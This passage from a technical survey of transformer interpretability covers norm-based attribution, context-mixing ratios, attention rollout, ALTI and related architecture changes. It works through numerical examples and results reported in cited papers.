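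The example also shows that a high cosine doesn't mean a large own share. The cosine between the head's sum and the token's value vector is 0.83, yet the token's own term has length 0.4 and the context term has length 1.13. If the token's attention weight on itself were zero, the cosine would still be 0.71.

XSA simplifies the sum used in norm-based attribution because its projection turns the token's own value vector into zero. The term αᵢᵢf(xᵢ) therefore disappears in every head, and the token's own input reaches the output of the attention block only through the residual connection. The attention output then comes entirely from context, apart from any constant output bias. A head can also contribute nothing by putting its weight on the current token, as an alternative to using an attention sink.

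Zhai trained models of three sizes with and without XSA, each on 100 billion tokens of web text with a context length of 2,048. For each size, Zhai chose the learning rate that worked best for standard attention and used it for XSA too. The table gives the average score in percent on eight tests of language, knowledge and reasoning. (The paper gives the middle size as both 1.3 and 1.4 billion.)

| Parameters | Standard attention | XSA | Gain in points |
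|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 53.22 | 53.48 | 0.26 |
| 1.3 billion | 56.16 | 57.19 | 1.03 |
| 2.7 billion | 58.06 | 59.42 | 1.36 |

The average gain rises with model size, but results on individual tests are noisy. The smallest model dropped 2.8 points on one test, and the middle one dropped 3.2 on another. The prediction loss is more consistent. XSA had the lower loss throughout training at all three sizes, at all four learning rates Zhai tried on the middle size, and with added sink tokens. Its advantage grew as Zhai lengthened the training sequences from 512 to 16,384 tokens, which fits the idea that the heads had more context to model.

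### A control for the similarity bias

A cosine can be high just because all the value vectors in a text are similar. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) tested for this by also comparing each head's output with the value vector of a random earlier token. They measured 5,408 heads in nine models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Pythia with 6.9 billion.

In GPT-2, the cosine was 0.48 with the token's own value and 0.30 with a random earlier token's value. In the largest Pythia model, the figures were 0.34 and 0.20. Across the nine models, similarity to a random earlier token's value accounted for 48 to 63 percent of the apparent bias, leaving an excess of 0.14 to 0.21. The split depends on text length. In GPT-2, the token-specific part was 24 percent of the cosine in texts of 64 tokens and 41 percent in texts of 1,024.

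The tendency toward the token's own value is therefore real, but about half as strong as the raw cosine suggests. Even the excess measures an angle, so it isn't a share of the output in the sense of the context-mixing ratio.

Basavaraj and Kumar also ran a small replication of the training result. They trained a model with 50.9 million parameters on 400 million tokens, from eight random starting points. One version could learn how much of the token's own direction to remove in each head, and a control could do the same with a fixed random direction. Removing the token's own direction lowered the loss by 0.0029 nats, while removing the random direction made no detectable difference.

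The gain is real but tiny, and the models learned to remove only part of the direction, between 14 and 47 percent on average depending on the layer. The control was also imperfect because it removed the same direction for every token, while XSA removes a different one for each. The benefit might therefore come from adapting the direction to each token, and not specifically from removing the token's own value. Basavaraj and Kumar suggest using an earlier token's value as the next control, but they haven't run that test or trained larger models.

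A high cosine is also a poor guide to what can be removed from an already trained model without affecting its loss. When the researchers removed the token's own direction from one head at a time, the correlation between the cosine and the change in loss was 0.46 in GPT-2, but −0.03 in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and 0.00 in a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The models in the training experiments, by contrast, had adapted to the removal from the start.

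Developers have adopted XSA where small gains matter. *Parameter Golf* (2026), an analysis of a competition to build very compact language models, reports 571 submissions that used it.

### Do deep layers need context in their value vectors?

The value vector of another token counts as context, but above the first layer it also contains information from the tokens around that one. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* whether this information is useful. They trained 12-layer models with 135 million parameters and computed the value vectors of some layers from the token's original embedding, while queries and keys still came from the residual stream. The table gives the prediction error on new text in bits per byte, where lower is better.

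| Value vectors in the changed layers | Layers changed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0.854 |
| Standard, with a learned scale | last 4 | 0.858 |
| From the embedding, with a learned scale | last 4 | 0.845 |
| Both kinds added, with learned scales | last 4 | 0.845 |
| From the embedding, with a learned scale | every second layer | 0.849 |
| The first layer's values | all 12 | 0.872 |

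In the last four layers, values without context worked better than standard ones, and adding the standard values back brought no further improvement. When the weights on the two kinds were learned, the weight on the standard values fell to almost zero in several layers. The learned scale alone didn't help. Using the first layer's values in every layer made the model worse than the standard one, so shallower layers seem to need values with context.

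He and colleagues then stored a separate table of value vectors, with one vector per vocabulary token, for each layer in the last third of the model, a design they call Bank of Values. At 780 million parameters and 100 billion training tokens, it had a lower prediction error than standard attention and a higher average score on 21 benchmarks. The score on LAMBADA, where predicting the last word of a passage requires reading the whole passage, rose from 50.4 to 52.1 percent.

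Deep heads in these models still use context, because they choose among tokens with queries and keys that depend on it, and they copy vectors from other positions. But each copied vector depends only on which token is at that position. This fits the finding that later positions in Llama make little use of what late layers compute at earlier ones. It isn't direct evidence about Llama, since the models in this study learned to work with such vectors during training, and the largest was about a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 70B.

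The design makes the context part easier to interpret for attribution. A long vector from the position of "bank" could mostly carry information about "river" in a standard model, but in a Bank of Values layer it can only carry information about "bank".

### Designs that change the accumulation

Developers have tried to control the growth of the stream in several ways, and these affect the token's own share differently. Stopping the growth is not the same as stopping the dilution. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that divides the stream by the square root of the number of sublayer outputs it contains. If hₙ is the nth output and sₙ the rescaled stream,

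sₙ = √((n − 1)/n) sₙ₋₁ + hₙ / √n

If a hundred orthogonal outputs each have norm 1, the ordinary stream has norm 10 and the rescaled one has norm 1. But the rescaling shortens the old part and the new output by the same factor, so the newest output is still a tenth as long as everything before it, and the context-mixing ratio is unchanged. The method makes sense for the Beam developers' purpose, which was to prevent extreme values in the stream.

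*LayerRoPE* (2026) lists other methods. LayerNorm Scaling multiplies the normalized input of layer ℓ by 1/√(ℓ + 1). This slows the residual stream's growth by making later outputs smaller, so it doesn't necessarily raise their share of the stream. Peri-LN, or Peri-Norm, normalizes each sublayer's output as well as its input, as Gemma does. The output's length then depends mainly on learned scaling weights, which developers usually exempt from weight decay. Figliolia and Millidge argue that these weights can let the outputs of late layers grow along with the stream, but that this makes the stream grow even faster.

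Their own design keeps each update in proportion to the stream. It first removes the part of a sublayer's output that is parallel to the stream, much as XSA removes the token's own direction within a head. Then it rescales the rest relative to the stream's current length ρ:

new stream = ρ × (direction of the stream + update at right angles to it)

An update a fifth as long as the stream at norm 10 would also be a fifth as long at norm 40, so attention's share no longer depends on how much the stream has accumulated. The model learns how large the update may be in each layer. In the reported tests, this lowered the training loss, most of all in the deepest models. Standard models reached stream norms up to 120 times larger.

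*HybridNorm* returns partly to BERT's arrangement. Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) normalize the stream after attention and let the residual connection around the feed-forward layer carry the normalized vector, so the stream can't accumulate over the whole depth. They also normalize the value vectors inside each head. This prevents a head from adding almost nothing by attending to a token with a very short value vector, unless the learned scaling or the output matrix shrinks that vector afterward. A 1.2-billion-parameter model of this kind averaged 63.25 percent on eight benchmarks, or 64.15 percent with an extra normalization in the first layer, compared with 62.99 percent for pre-norm.

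Attention Residuals replace the residual sum with a softmax-weighted average, so the input to a layer can't be longer than the longest vector in the average. The formula in *Depth Memory* uses normalized copies of the earlier outputs in the softmax scores, so length alone can't give an output a large weight.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, trained a 48-billion-parameter model of this kind on 1.4 trillion tokens. The lengths of the layers' outputs were more even across depth than with ordinary residual connections, and performance improved on every task they tested. Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains, so large models usually group them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that sums the outputs of eight sublayers at a time and applies the softmax weights to these sums.

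With Attention Residuals, an attention output no longer has one fixed share of the stream. A later layer might draw 30 percent of its input from the attention output of layer 5, and the layer after that might draw almost nothing from it. A researcher therefore has to scale each vector in the decomposition by the depth weight of the layer that reads it, and a block's context-mixing ratio depends on which later layer the researcher chooses. Hyper-connections, which keep several parallel streams at each position, raise a similar problem, because the same attention output can have a different share in each stream.

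## From one layer to the whole model

Each attention block in BERT-base passes on mostly the token's own input, yet the vector that leaves the last layer can consist mostly of context. Small additions of context accumulate over the layers, and a per-layer analysis counts context from earlier layers as part of a position's own input.

The average context-mixing ratio in BERT-base is 18.8 percent, which leaves 81.2 percent for the token itself. If each of the 12 layers keeps 81.2 percent of what it receives, the part of the final vector that has stayed at its position since the embedding is

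0.812¹² ≈ 0.08, or 8 percent.

The share of a token's own input drops below half after four layers. In a deep model, this share can become small even if each block has a low mixing ratio. BERT-large mixes in only 14.9 percent from other tokens per block, but the same calculation over its 24 layers leaves the token's own input with a 2 percent share.

The calculation multiplies the shares as if they were fractions of a whole, but they are based on vector lengths, and the length of a sum depends on the directions of the vectors added. If the context added at each layer is at right angles to everything already in the vector, parts of length 0.812 and 0.188 make a vector of length 0.834, and the token's own part is 97 percent as long as the whole. After 12 such layers, the original vector would still be 73 percent as long as the final one, and all the accumulated context would be 68 percent as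 long. The same measured ratios could therefore leave the token with a share of 8 percent or about half.

The calculation also omits the feed-forward layers and any information that leaves a position and later returns. In BERT, "river" can take in information from "bank" at one layer, and "bank" can take it back at the next. This can't happen in a left-to-right model, where information only moves to later positions.

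### Rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout to account for all such paths. It starts from their half-share map for each layer, A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I, where W is the table of attention weights averaged over the heads. Multiplying the maps of all L layers gives the rollout:

R = A⁽ᴸ⁾ A⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ … A⁽¹⁾

Cell (i, j) of R estimates how much input token j contributes to position i in the last layer. The matrix product multiplies the shares along each path from j to i and adds up the results for all paths.

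As an invented example, take a two-token text in which every layer has the same attention weights. "River" gives 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to "bank", and "bank" gives 0.8 to "river" and 0.2 to itself. With a residual share of 0.5, the rows of A are (0.8, 0.2) for "river" and (0.4, 0.6) for "bank". After two layers, the share of "river" in the vector at "bank" is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56,

and the share of "bank" is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44. With a residual share of 0.8, the rows become (0.92, 0.08) and (0.16, 0.84), and "bank" keeps 72 percent. The table splits the vector at "bank" by origin, in percent.

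| Residual share | Layers | From "bank", never left | From "bank", left and returned | From "river" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 36.0 | 8.0 | 56.0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 70.6 | 1.3 | 28.2 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.2 | 33.1 | 66.7 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 64.2 |

The assumed share makes a large difference after two layers and almost none after twelve. By then the rows for the two positions are nearly the same as well: with a residual share of 0.8, "river" makes up 64 percent of the vector at "bank" and 68 percent of its own. (Returning information matters so much here because there are only two tokens.)

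Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, explain this convergence with a classical theory of matrix products. They measure the largest difference between any two rows on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With the larger residual share in the example, this difference falls from 0.58 after two layers to 0.04 after twelve. When it is small, every row is close to the average, so the rollout still ranks the input tokens but hardly distinguishes between positions. Biccari and colleagues saw the rows converge with depth in transformers they had trained to predict age from blood chemistry and other measurements. They caution that convergence alone is not evidence that a model has learned anything.

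Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. In a small BERT-type sentiment model, they compared both measures with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. They warned that rollout would favor the first tokens in left-to-right models, because every later position can attend to them.

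### What one number per vector leaves out

Rollout treats each vector as a weighted average of the vectors in the layer below. An attention head first multiplies those vectors by its value and output matrices, which can keep one part of a vector and discard another. Suppose the vector at "bank" is (4, 1) after the first layer, with (4, 0) coming from "bank" and (0, 1) from "river". Measured by length, "bank" has a share of 80 percent and "river" 20 percent. If a head in the next layer copies only the second coordinate, everything it copies comes from "river", but rollout still attributes 80 percent of it to "bank".

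Rollout also loses signs. A later layer could add (0, −1) and completely remove what came from "river", but rollout would count this as another contribution because shares are never negative. Replacing the attention weights with the norms of the weighted vectors improves each layer's map but solves neither problem, because the maps still contain no directions when they are multiplied.

A partial remedy is to use the product only for the mixing in lower layers and keep the vectors for the last step. Ferrando and colleagues (2023) first calculate how much each position's vector adds to the score of the predicted word. They then divide it among the input tokens with a rollout of maps from ALTI, a measure based on distances between vectors. In their example, the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 points to the score of "time". The input word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter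 of the second, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 points.

On grammar tests, this approach mostly did no better than assuming that each position still represents its own token. It did better when the word that determined the correct prediction was far away, as when a verb has to agree with a distant subject.

### Measured residual shares

Rollout does not have to assume a residual share of one half. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured the share in ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They write each layer's map as (1 − λ)I + λA, where λ is attention's share. For a residual stream x and an attention output a,

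λ = (‖x + a‖ + ‖a‖ − ‖x‖) / (2‖x + a‖)

This averages two measures of how much length attention adds: the norm of its output, and the change in the stream's norm when that output is added. If the stream has norm 10 and the attention output has norm 2, λ is 17 percent when the two point in the same direction, 11 percent when they are at right angles, and zero when they point in opposite directions.

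The researchers compared the resulting rollouts with gradients, which show how much a small change to each input token affects the probability of the predicted next token. They measured the mismatch as the average distance that influence would have to move along the text to make the two match, as a fraction of the text's length. Over three datasets of 256-token texts, the mean distance was 0.62 without a residual connection, 0.60 with a half share and 0.09 with the measured shares.

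The half share does so badly because these models are deep. Over 36 layers, the residual path's share falls to 0.5³⁶, less than a ten-billionth, and nearly all the influence ends up on the first token. The half share's disadvantage was smaller in some tests with 2,048 tokens. In three of the smaller models, the distances were 0.15 to 0.20 with the half share and 0.14 to 0.16 with the measured one.

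Direction also matters for the share. When Herasimchyk and colleagues calculated the share from lengths alone, as ‖a‖ / (‖x‖ + ‖a‖), the mean distance on one dataset was 0.24 instead of 0.10. In Qwen2.5-72B, the distance was 0.48 instead of 0.12, probably because small overestimates of attention's share compound over that model's 80 layers.

They also predicted that strengthening every attention output by a fifth would move influence toward early tokens, and that weakening it would move influence toward recent ones. Curve-fitting could not have produced this prediction. The measured changes went in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons, although most were smaller than predicted and four were too small to distinguish from zero.

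A three-token example shows why early tokens gain influence over successive layers. Each position attends equally to itself and every earlier position. Without a residual connection, each token contributes a third of the last position's output after one layer. After two layers, the first, second and third tokens contribute 61, 28 and 11 percent, because the second position has also taken in the first token. With a residual share of 0.8 in each layer, the contributions after two layers are 13, 12 and 75 percent, so the middle token has the least influence.

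*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derived this U-shape for any depth. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, the predicted profile had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the measured gradients. The trained model kept the overall shape and added sharp peaks, some at document boundaries. Part of the influence pattern in a trained model therefore comes from the architecture and is weak evidence of what the model has learned to use.

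Whether the own path survives in ever deeper models depends on how quickly attention's share, λ, falls from layer to layer. If λ were 1/(t + 1) at layer t, the path would keep 1/81 after 80 layers and shrink toward zero with more. If λ were 1/(t + 1)², the path would never fall below one half. Under assumptions that keep the weights bounded, Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that later tokens retain influence if the shares have a finite sum, and that otherwise everything collapses onto the first token.

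### Recovering a token and measuring its share

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that the original token is not hard to recover from a deep vector in BERT-base, even if context makes up most of that vector. They passed 408 sentence pairs through the model and trained a linear map from the vectors at each layer back to the input embeddings. The map's output counted as correct if it was closer to the right embedding than to any other in the same text. Guessing would succeed 1.7 percent of the time.

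At the last layer, the map identified 93 percent of the tokens. A map trained only on the last layer did even better on most earlier ones. Without a map, the vectors stayed close to their input embeddings up to layer 4 and then became steadily harder to identify. BERT's input embeddings also encode position, which could help with identification. Brunner and colleagues considered this unlikely to explain the result, since an earlier study had found that BERT discards much of the position information after layer 3.

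They then measured the token's share with gradients. For each vector in the model, they calculated the gradient with respect to each input embedding and divided each gradient's norm by the sum of the norms. The median share of the token at the same position was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the twelfth. That token was always the largest contributor in the first three layers. In the last two, another token contributed more at 30 percent of positions.

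The 10.7 percent is close to the 8 percent from the multiplication, but mostly by coincidence. The gradients include the feed-forward layers and each token's effect on the attention weights. Adding up separate norms also inflates the context's share, as it does in an attention map. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7 percent is about six times the 1.7 percent that each token would get from an equal division.

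A token can be identified from a vector even when its own share is small, because the vector only has to be closer to that token's embedding than to any other. Suppose that a vector is the sum of the token's own embedding, with length 1, and 57 other embeddings, each with length 0.4, all at right angles. If we calculate the share from the length of each part, the token's own share is 1 / (1 + 57 × 0.4), or about 4 percent. The vector is still closer in direction to the token's own embedding than to any of the others.

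A learned map can identify a token from its vector even when another token contributes more to that vector. If the model keeps the token's identity in a few directions that context rarely uses, the map can amplify those directions and ignore the rest. Some of the information could also come from context, because BERT is trained to predict words from their surroundings. The 93 percent result therefore shows that the identity can be recovered from the vector, but not how much of the vector it takes up or whether it arrived through the residual connection.

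The result doesn't carry over fully to left-to-right models. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to identify the current and preceding tokens from the vectors in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of words split into several tokens, and of names such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. Llama-2, for example, splits "northeastern" into four tokens, the last of them "astern". They suggest that the model overwrites the separate pieces with a representation of the whole word or name. Their test was harder than the one for BERT, since the classifiers had to pick from the entire vocabulary.

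The pieces are no longer easy to read out, but *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts still almost surely lead to different vectors in a left-to-right transformer. Its algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the vectors at every position of one layer by trying candidate tokens one position at a time and checking which produces a match. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the remaining difficulty is doing this efficiently. Even a tiny difference between vectors is enough to identify the right token, so exact recovery doesn't show how large a token's share is.

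### Tracing routes through language models

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) traces how information reaches a single prediction. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the vectors at each position, before and after each sublayer, and whose edges are attention heads, feed-forward layers and residual connections. An edge's importance depends on how much the node's vector would shrink without the vector that edge adds, a measure taken from ALTI. The method starts from the final vector and works down through the model, following every edge whose importance exceeds a threshold.

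This keeps routes that rollout would reduce to almost nothing. A path of ten edges with an importance of 0.05 each has a product of about one ten-trillionth, but with a threshold of 0.01 every edge stays in the graph. The graph shows which connections matter where they occur, but not each input token's share of the final vector. Building it takes only one run of the model. For 50 examples of a standard task, Ferrando and Voita needed 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated method that replaces internal vectors and measures the effect on the output.

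The method is fast, but it tends to find larger graphs with more general-purpose components, according to *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models. In GPT-2, the method found the heads that earlier experiments had linked to a task, along with others that were active for almost any text. Comparing the task with similar sentences removed most of these general heads.

In Llama 2 7B, context enters mainly in the lower layers. Across 1,000 sentences, individual attention heads passed the threshold most often in those layers. Some of the most important heads took more than half of their input from the previous token. Others, in the lower part of the model, combined pieces of the same word. Similarly, *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that attention weights from the second piece of a word to the first are high in the first two or three layers, then fall by up to about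 90 percent.

The pattern varies by token. At the first period in a text, nearly all of Llama 2's layers add almost nothing to the vector, so the residual connection passes it on virtually unchanged. For later positions, this period works much like the start-of-text token, even when it belongs to an abbreviation such as "St." Averaging the own share across tokens would hide such positions.

Replacing vectors gives more direct evidence. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) overwrote the vectors of earlier tokens with random ones at a chosen layer in four language models. On their four tasks, this often reduced performance only slightly in the last 30 to 50 percent of the layers, but could reduce it to chance in earlier layers. Csordás and colleagues later found a similar division in Llama 3.1. Context thus seems to reach the final position mostly in the first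 part of the model, with later layers processing what is already there.

A threshold can discard an input that matters, because later layers can amplify a signal that received little attention. *Sightline* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) proves that a small change to an input can affect the output only along routes of nonzero attention. Within a head, the change acts through the copied vector and the attention score, and both effects are proportional to the attention weight. The paper also proves that a head can attend heavily to an input without using it.

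Newer versions change how the method scores edges. *Harmonic Circuit* (2026), which applies it to models that compose music, sums what all heads take from a token, then measures the effect of removing that sum. Ferrando and Voita score each head separately and then add the scores. If two heads copy opposite vectors from the same token, separate scoring can give the token a positive contribution, while scoring the sum gives it none.

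Other work extends the graphs across generated text. When a model solves a math problem step by step, a number in the prompt may affect the answer only through an intermediate result that the model wrote down. A method that measures only direct influence would miss this effect. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a method that scores the direct influence of all earlier tokens on each generated token, then passes the influence back through the generated tokens to the prompt.

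Attention weights need adjusting before they can serve this purpose. The weights a position assigns add up to 1, but the weights a token receives do not. If 50 later tokens each give a token a weight of 0.1, that token passes on five units of influence, however little it received. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) rescales the weights so that each token's outgoing influence adds up to 1, and counts only paths that reach the answer. It uses the resulting scores to choose which tokens in a model's reasoning get more weight during further training. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes a method for models that take both images and text. The method calculates token-to-token scores from a single run, then replaces the image or the prompt in extra runs to set the total credit for each.

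## Length, direction and removal as measures of contribution

The premise of norm-based attribution is that an input with a longer vector contributes more to the output. Two small examples show where this premise can fail.

In the first example, the token's own part is (1, 0), and two context tokens supply (5, 0) and (−5, 0). If we add the norms, the context's share is 10/11, or 91 percent. If we add the vectors first, the context part is zero and so is its share. Zero is the right share for the context as a whole, because the output would still be (1, 0) without it. But it is wrong for either context token alone, because removing (5, 0) would change the output to (−4, 0) and removing (−5, 0) would change it to (6, 0).

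In the second example, the token's own part is (10, 0) and a single context token supplies (0, 1). The context's share is 1/11, or 9 percent, by either method. But if the next step uses only the second coordinate, everything it uses comes from the context. This could happen when a model has to choose between "do" and "does". If the first coordinate raises the scores of both words equally and the second raises only one of them, the difference between their scores comes entirely from the context.

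The context-mixing ratio avoids the cancellation error. The readout error is harder to avoid because whether a short vector matters depends on what later layers do with it, and the parts of one block's output contain no information about that.

### ALTI: distance to the output

Ferrando and colleagues gave two reasons for distrusting norms when they introduced ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) in 2022. One is that a norm ignores a vector's direction. In models like BERT, the vectors that leave an attention block tend to point in similar directions, but the vectors Fᵢ(xⱼ) that make them up are more spread out, especially in the first layers. Two tokens can therefore supply vectors of equal length when only one of them points toward the output.

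The other reason is that a few coordinates in these models have very large values, and the Euclidean norm exaggerates them by squaring every coordinate. In a vector with one coordinate of 10 and a hundred coordinates of 1, the large one makes up half of the squared length but only 9 percent of the sum of absolute values. ALTI uses that sum, the Manhattan norm ‖v‖₁, and measures how close each token's vector comes to the block's output x̃ᵢ:

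dᵢⱼ = ‖x̃ᵢ − Fᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁

cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖x̃ᵢ‖₁ − dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, ‖x̃ᵢ‖₁ − dᵢₖ)

A vector equal to the output has distance zero and gets the most credit. A vector at least as far from the output as the zero vector gets none. Dividing the contributions to each position by their sum makes them add up to 1, and rollout then combines the layers.

In the cancellation example, the output (1, 0) has norm 1. The token's own part contributes 1 − 0 = 1. The values for the context vectors, 1 − 4 and 1 − 6, are negative, so the formula sets them to zero. The context's share is therefore 0 percent, as in the context-mixing ratio. In the readout example, the output (10, 1) has norm 11, the own part contributes 11 − 1 = 10, and the context contributes 11 − 10 = 1. The context's share is again 9 percent, so ALTI doesn't correct the readout error.

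### Deletion tests

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by deleting the tokens it ranked highest and recording how far the model's probability for its original answer fell. They deleted up to half of the tokens and averaged the drops to get a score called comprehensiveness. A larger drop means the method found tokens the model needed. The table gives the results for BERT. Integrated gradients, the strongest gradient method on average, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. GlobEnc combines norms by rollout.

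| Task | Rollout of attention weights | GlobEnc | Integrated gradients | ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short sentences (SST-2) | 0.074 | 0.174 | 0.223 | 0.317 |
| Restaurant and business reviews (Yelp) | 0.076 | 0.118 | 0.111 | 0.255 |
| Movie reviews (IMDB) | 0.090 | 0.207 | 0.214 | 0.308 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.108 | 0.251 | 0.315 | 0.372 |

The paper also gives ALTI's Yelp score as 0.221 in another comparison. In the reverse test, which keeps only the highest-ranked tokens, ALTI again did better than GlobEnc on all four tasks. On the short sentences, the probability fell by 0.044 with ALTI's choice of tokens and by 0.125 with GlobEnc's.

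GlobEnc differs from ALTI in more than its use of norms, so Ferrando and colleagues also compared Euclidean distances with Euclidean norms directly, using rollout for both. Distances did better in all 12 combinations of model and task. On SST-2, the score for BERT was 0.300 with distances and 0.134 with norms. Switching to the Manhattan distance, which gives outlier coordinates less weight, raised it only to 0.317. In BERT, taking account of direction therefore helped much more than reducing the weight of outlier coordinates, although the Manhattan distance made more difference in RoBERTa.

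ALTI did less well in a test by other researchers. In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) replaced the top-ranked tokens with BERT's mask token. A sentence with mask tokens is more familiar to the model than one with missing words. ALTI still beat GlobEnc on all four of their tasks, but integrated gradients beat ALTI on two. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, the average drops were 0.498 for GlobEnc, 0.515 for ALTI and 0.579 for integrated gradients. ALTI's advantage over norms therefore seems fairly secure, while its advantage over gradients depends on the task and the test.

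ALTI also did better at matching words to their translations. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, compared alignments from one layer of a German-to-English model with human ones. The error rate was 47.7 percent for attention weights, 41.4 for attention norms, 42.5 for norms with the residual connection and normalization, and 38.8 for ALTI's distances. They caution that a method can match human alignments without correctly describing what the model does.

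The choice of measure can also affect the estimate of a token's own share across a whole model. With ALTI, the token at the same position supplied 41 percent of the final vector in that model's six-layer encoder, and more than 47 percent in a 12-layer multilingual one. Using gradients, Brunner and colleagues had found a median of 10.7 percent in BERT. The models also differ, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the measure.

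### Is closeness to the output a sound measure?

The distance formula is easier to judge one coordinate at a time. If the output has the value o in some coordinate and a token's vector has the value v, the token's credit there, before the cutoff at zero, is

|o| − |o − v|

The credit is |v| when v has the same sign as o and is no larger in magnitude, and −|v| when v has the opposite sign. Small vectors unrelated to the output therefore get about as many positive credits as negative ones, so having many of them in the context inflates its share less with ALTI than when we add their norms. They still inflate it somewhat because the cutoff keeps the positive totals and discards the negative ones.

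The formula is less convincing for large vectors. If v is more than twice o, the credit is negative even though the token pushes the coordinate in the right direction. If two tokens supply (2, 0) and (−1, 0), the output is (1, 0). The vector (2, 0) is at distance 1 from the output, as far as the zero vector, so its credit is zero. The other vector also gets zero, so the formula divides by zero. Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates and are unlikely to produce this exact case, but it shows that closeness to the output is not the same as contribution to it.

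ALTI also underestimates contributions that remove information. If the token's own part is (6, 6) and the context adds (0, −4), the output is (6, 2). The context removes two-thirds of the second coordinate and turns the output by 27 degrees, but ALTI gives it a contribution of zero because its L1 distance from the output, 12, exceeds the output's L1 norm, 8. A head that erases a feature from the residual stream could get a zero for the same reason. The deletion tests are evidence that ALTI ranks input tokens usefully over a whole model, but they don't show that a zero in one layer's map means no effect.

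### What the exact split holds fixed

The exact split of the attention block treats the attention weights and the normalization's scale as constants, although both depend on the token's own input. Gradient methods can do the same. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that multiplying each input by its gradient gives contributions that don't add up across attention heads, so some heads get too much credit and others too little. Its remedy, which *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) also uses, is to hold the same two quantities constant. The contributions then add up, but they leave out any influence an input has by changing those quantities.

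The query is one such influence. Let uₖ be the amount that token k's transformed vector contributes in some direction of interest, such as the difference between the scores of two words. A head's output in that direction is S = Σₖ αᵢₖ uₖ. If sᵢⱼ is the score that the softmax turns into the weight αᵢⱼ, the derivative of the softmax gives

∂S/∂sᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ (uⱼ − S)

Raising a token's score therefore raises S if that token supplies more than the current average, and lowers S if it supplies less. If all the transformed vectors contribute the same amount, S does not depend on where the head attends.

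In an invented example, the attention head at "bank" gives weight 0.5 to "river", which has a value of 10, and 0.5 to "the", which has a value of 0, so its output is 5. If a change in the vector at "bank" raises the score of "river" by 1, the weight of "river" rises to 0.73 and the output to 7.3. A split that treats the weights as fixed attributes all 7.3 to "river" and nothing to "bank", although only the vector at "bank" changed.

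*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes a method that credits such effects by passing this derivative back through the query to "bank" and through the keys to the tokens "bank" can attend to. But a derivative measures only the effect of small changes. If "river" already has all the weight, then S = uⱼ and the derivative is zero, even though a very different query could shift the attention to other tokens.

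The normalization scale is the other omitted influence. In the readout example, RMSNorm divides (10, 1) by 7.1, which leaves 0.14 in the second coordinate. Without the token's own part, it would divide (0, 1) by 0.71 and leave 1.41. The own part makes the normalized second coordinate ten times smaller, even though it adds nothing to that coordinate. The scale cancels in the context-mixing ratio of a post-norm block, so omitting it doesn't make that ratio wrong, but the scale matters for predicting what would happen without one of the parts.

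### Models that run without layer normalization

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how large this error can be. They studied direct logit attribution, which estimates how much a component adds to a word's score while holding the scale of the final normalization fixed. For comparison, they subtracted the component from the final residual stream and let the normalization compute a new scale. With r for the residual stream, c for the component's output and W for the matrix that produces the scores, the two quantities are

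attribution = LayerNorm with the scale of r, applied to c, times W

direct effect = LayerNorm(r) W − LayerNorm(r − c) W

They compared the two for every attention head of the smallest GPT-2 on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average difference was 49 percent of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 30 to 66 percent.

A numerical example shows how a small change of scale can cause such a large error. Suppose a word's score of 20 is divided by a scale of 10, giving a final score of 2. If a head supplies 0.1 of the 20, attribution with a fixed scale credits it with 0.1 / 10 = +0.01. If removing the head lowers the scale to 9.9, the new score is 19.9 / 9.9 = 2.01, so the head's true effect is −0.01. The head raised the word's score directly but lowered it more by making the stream longer.

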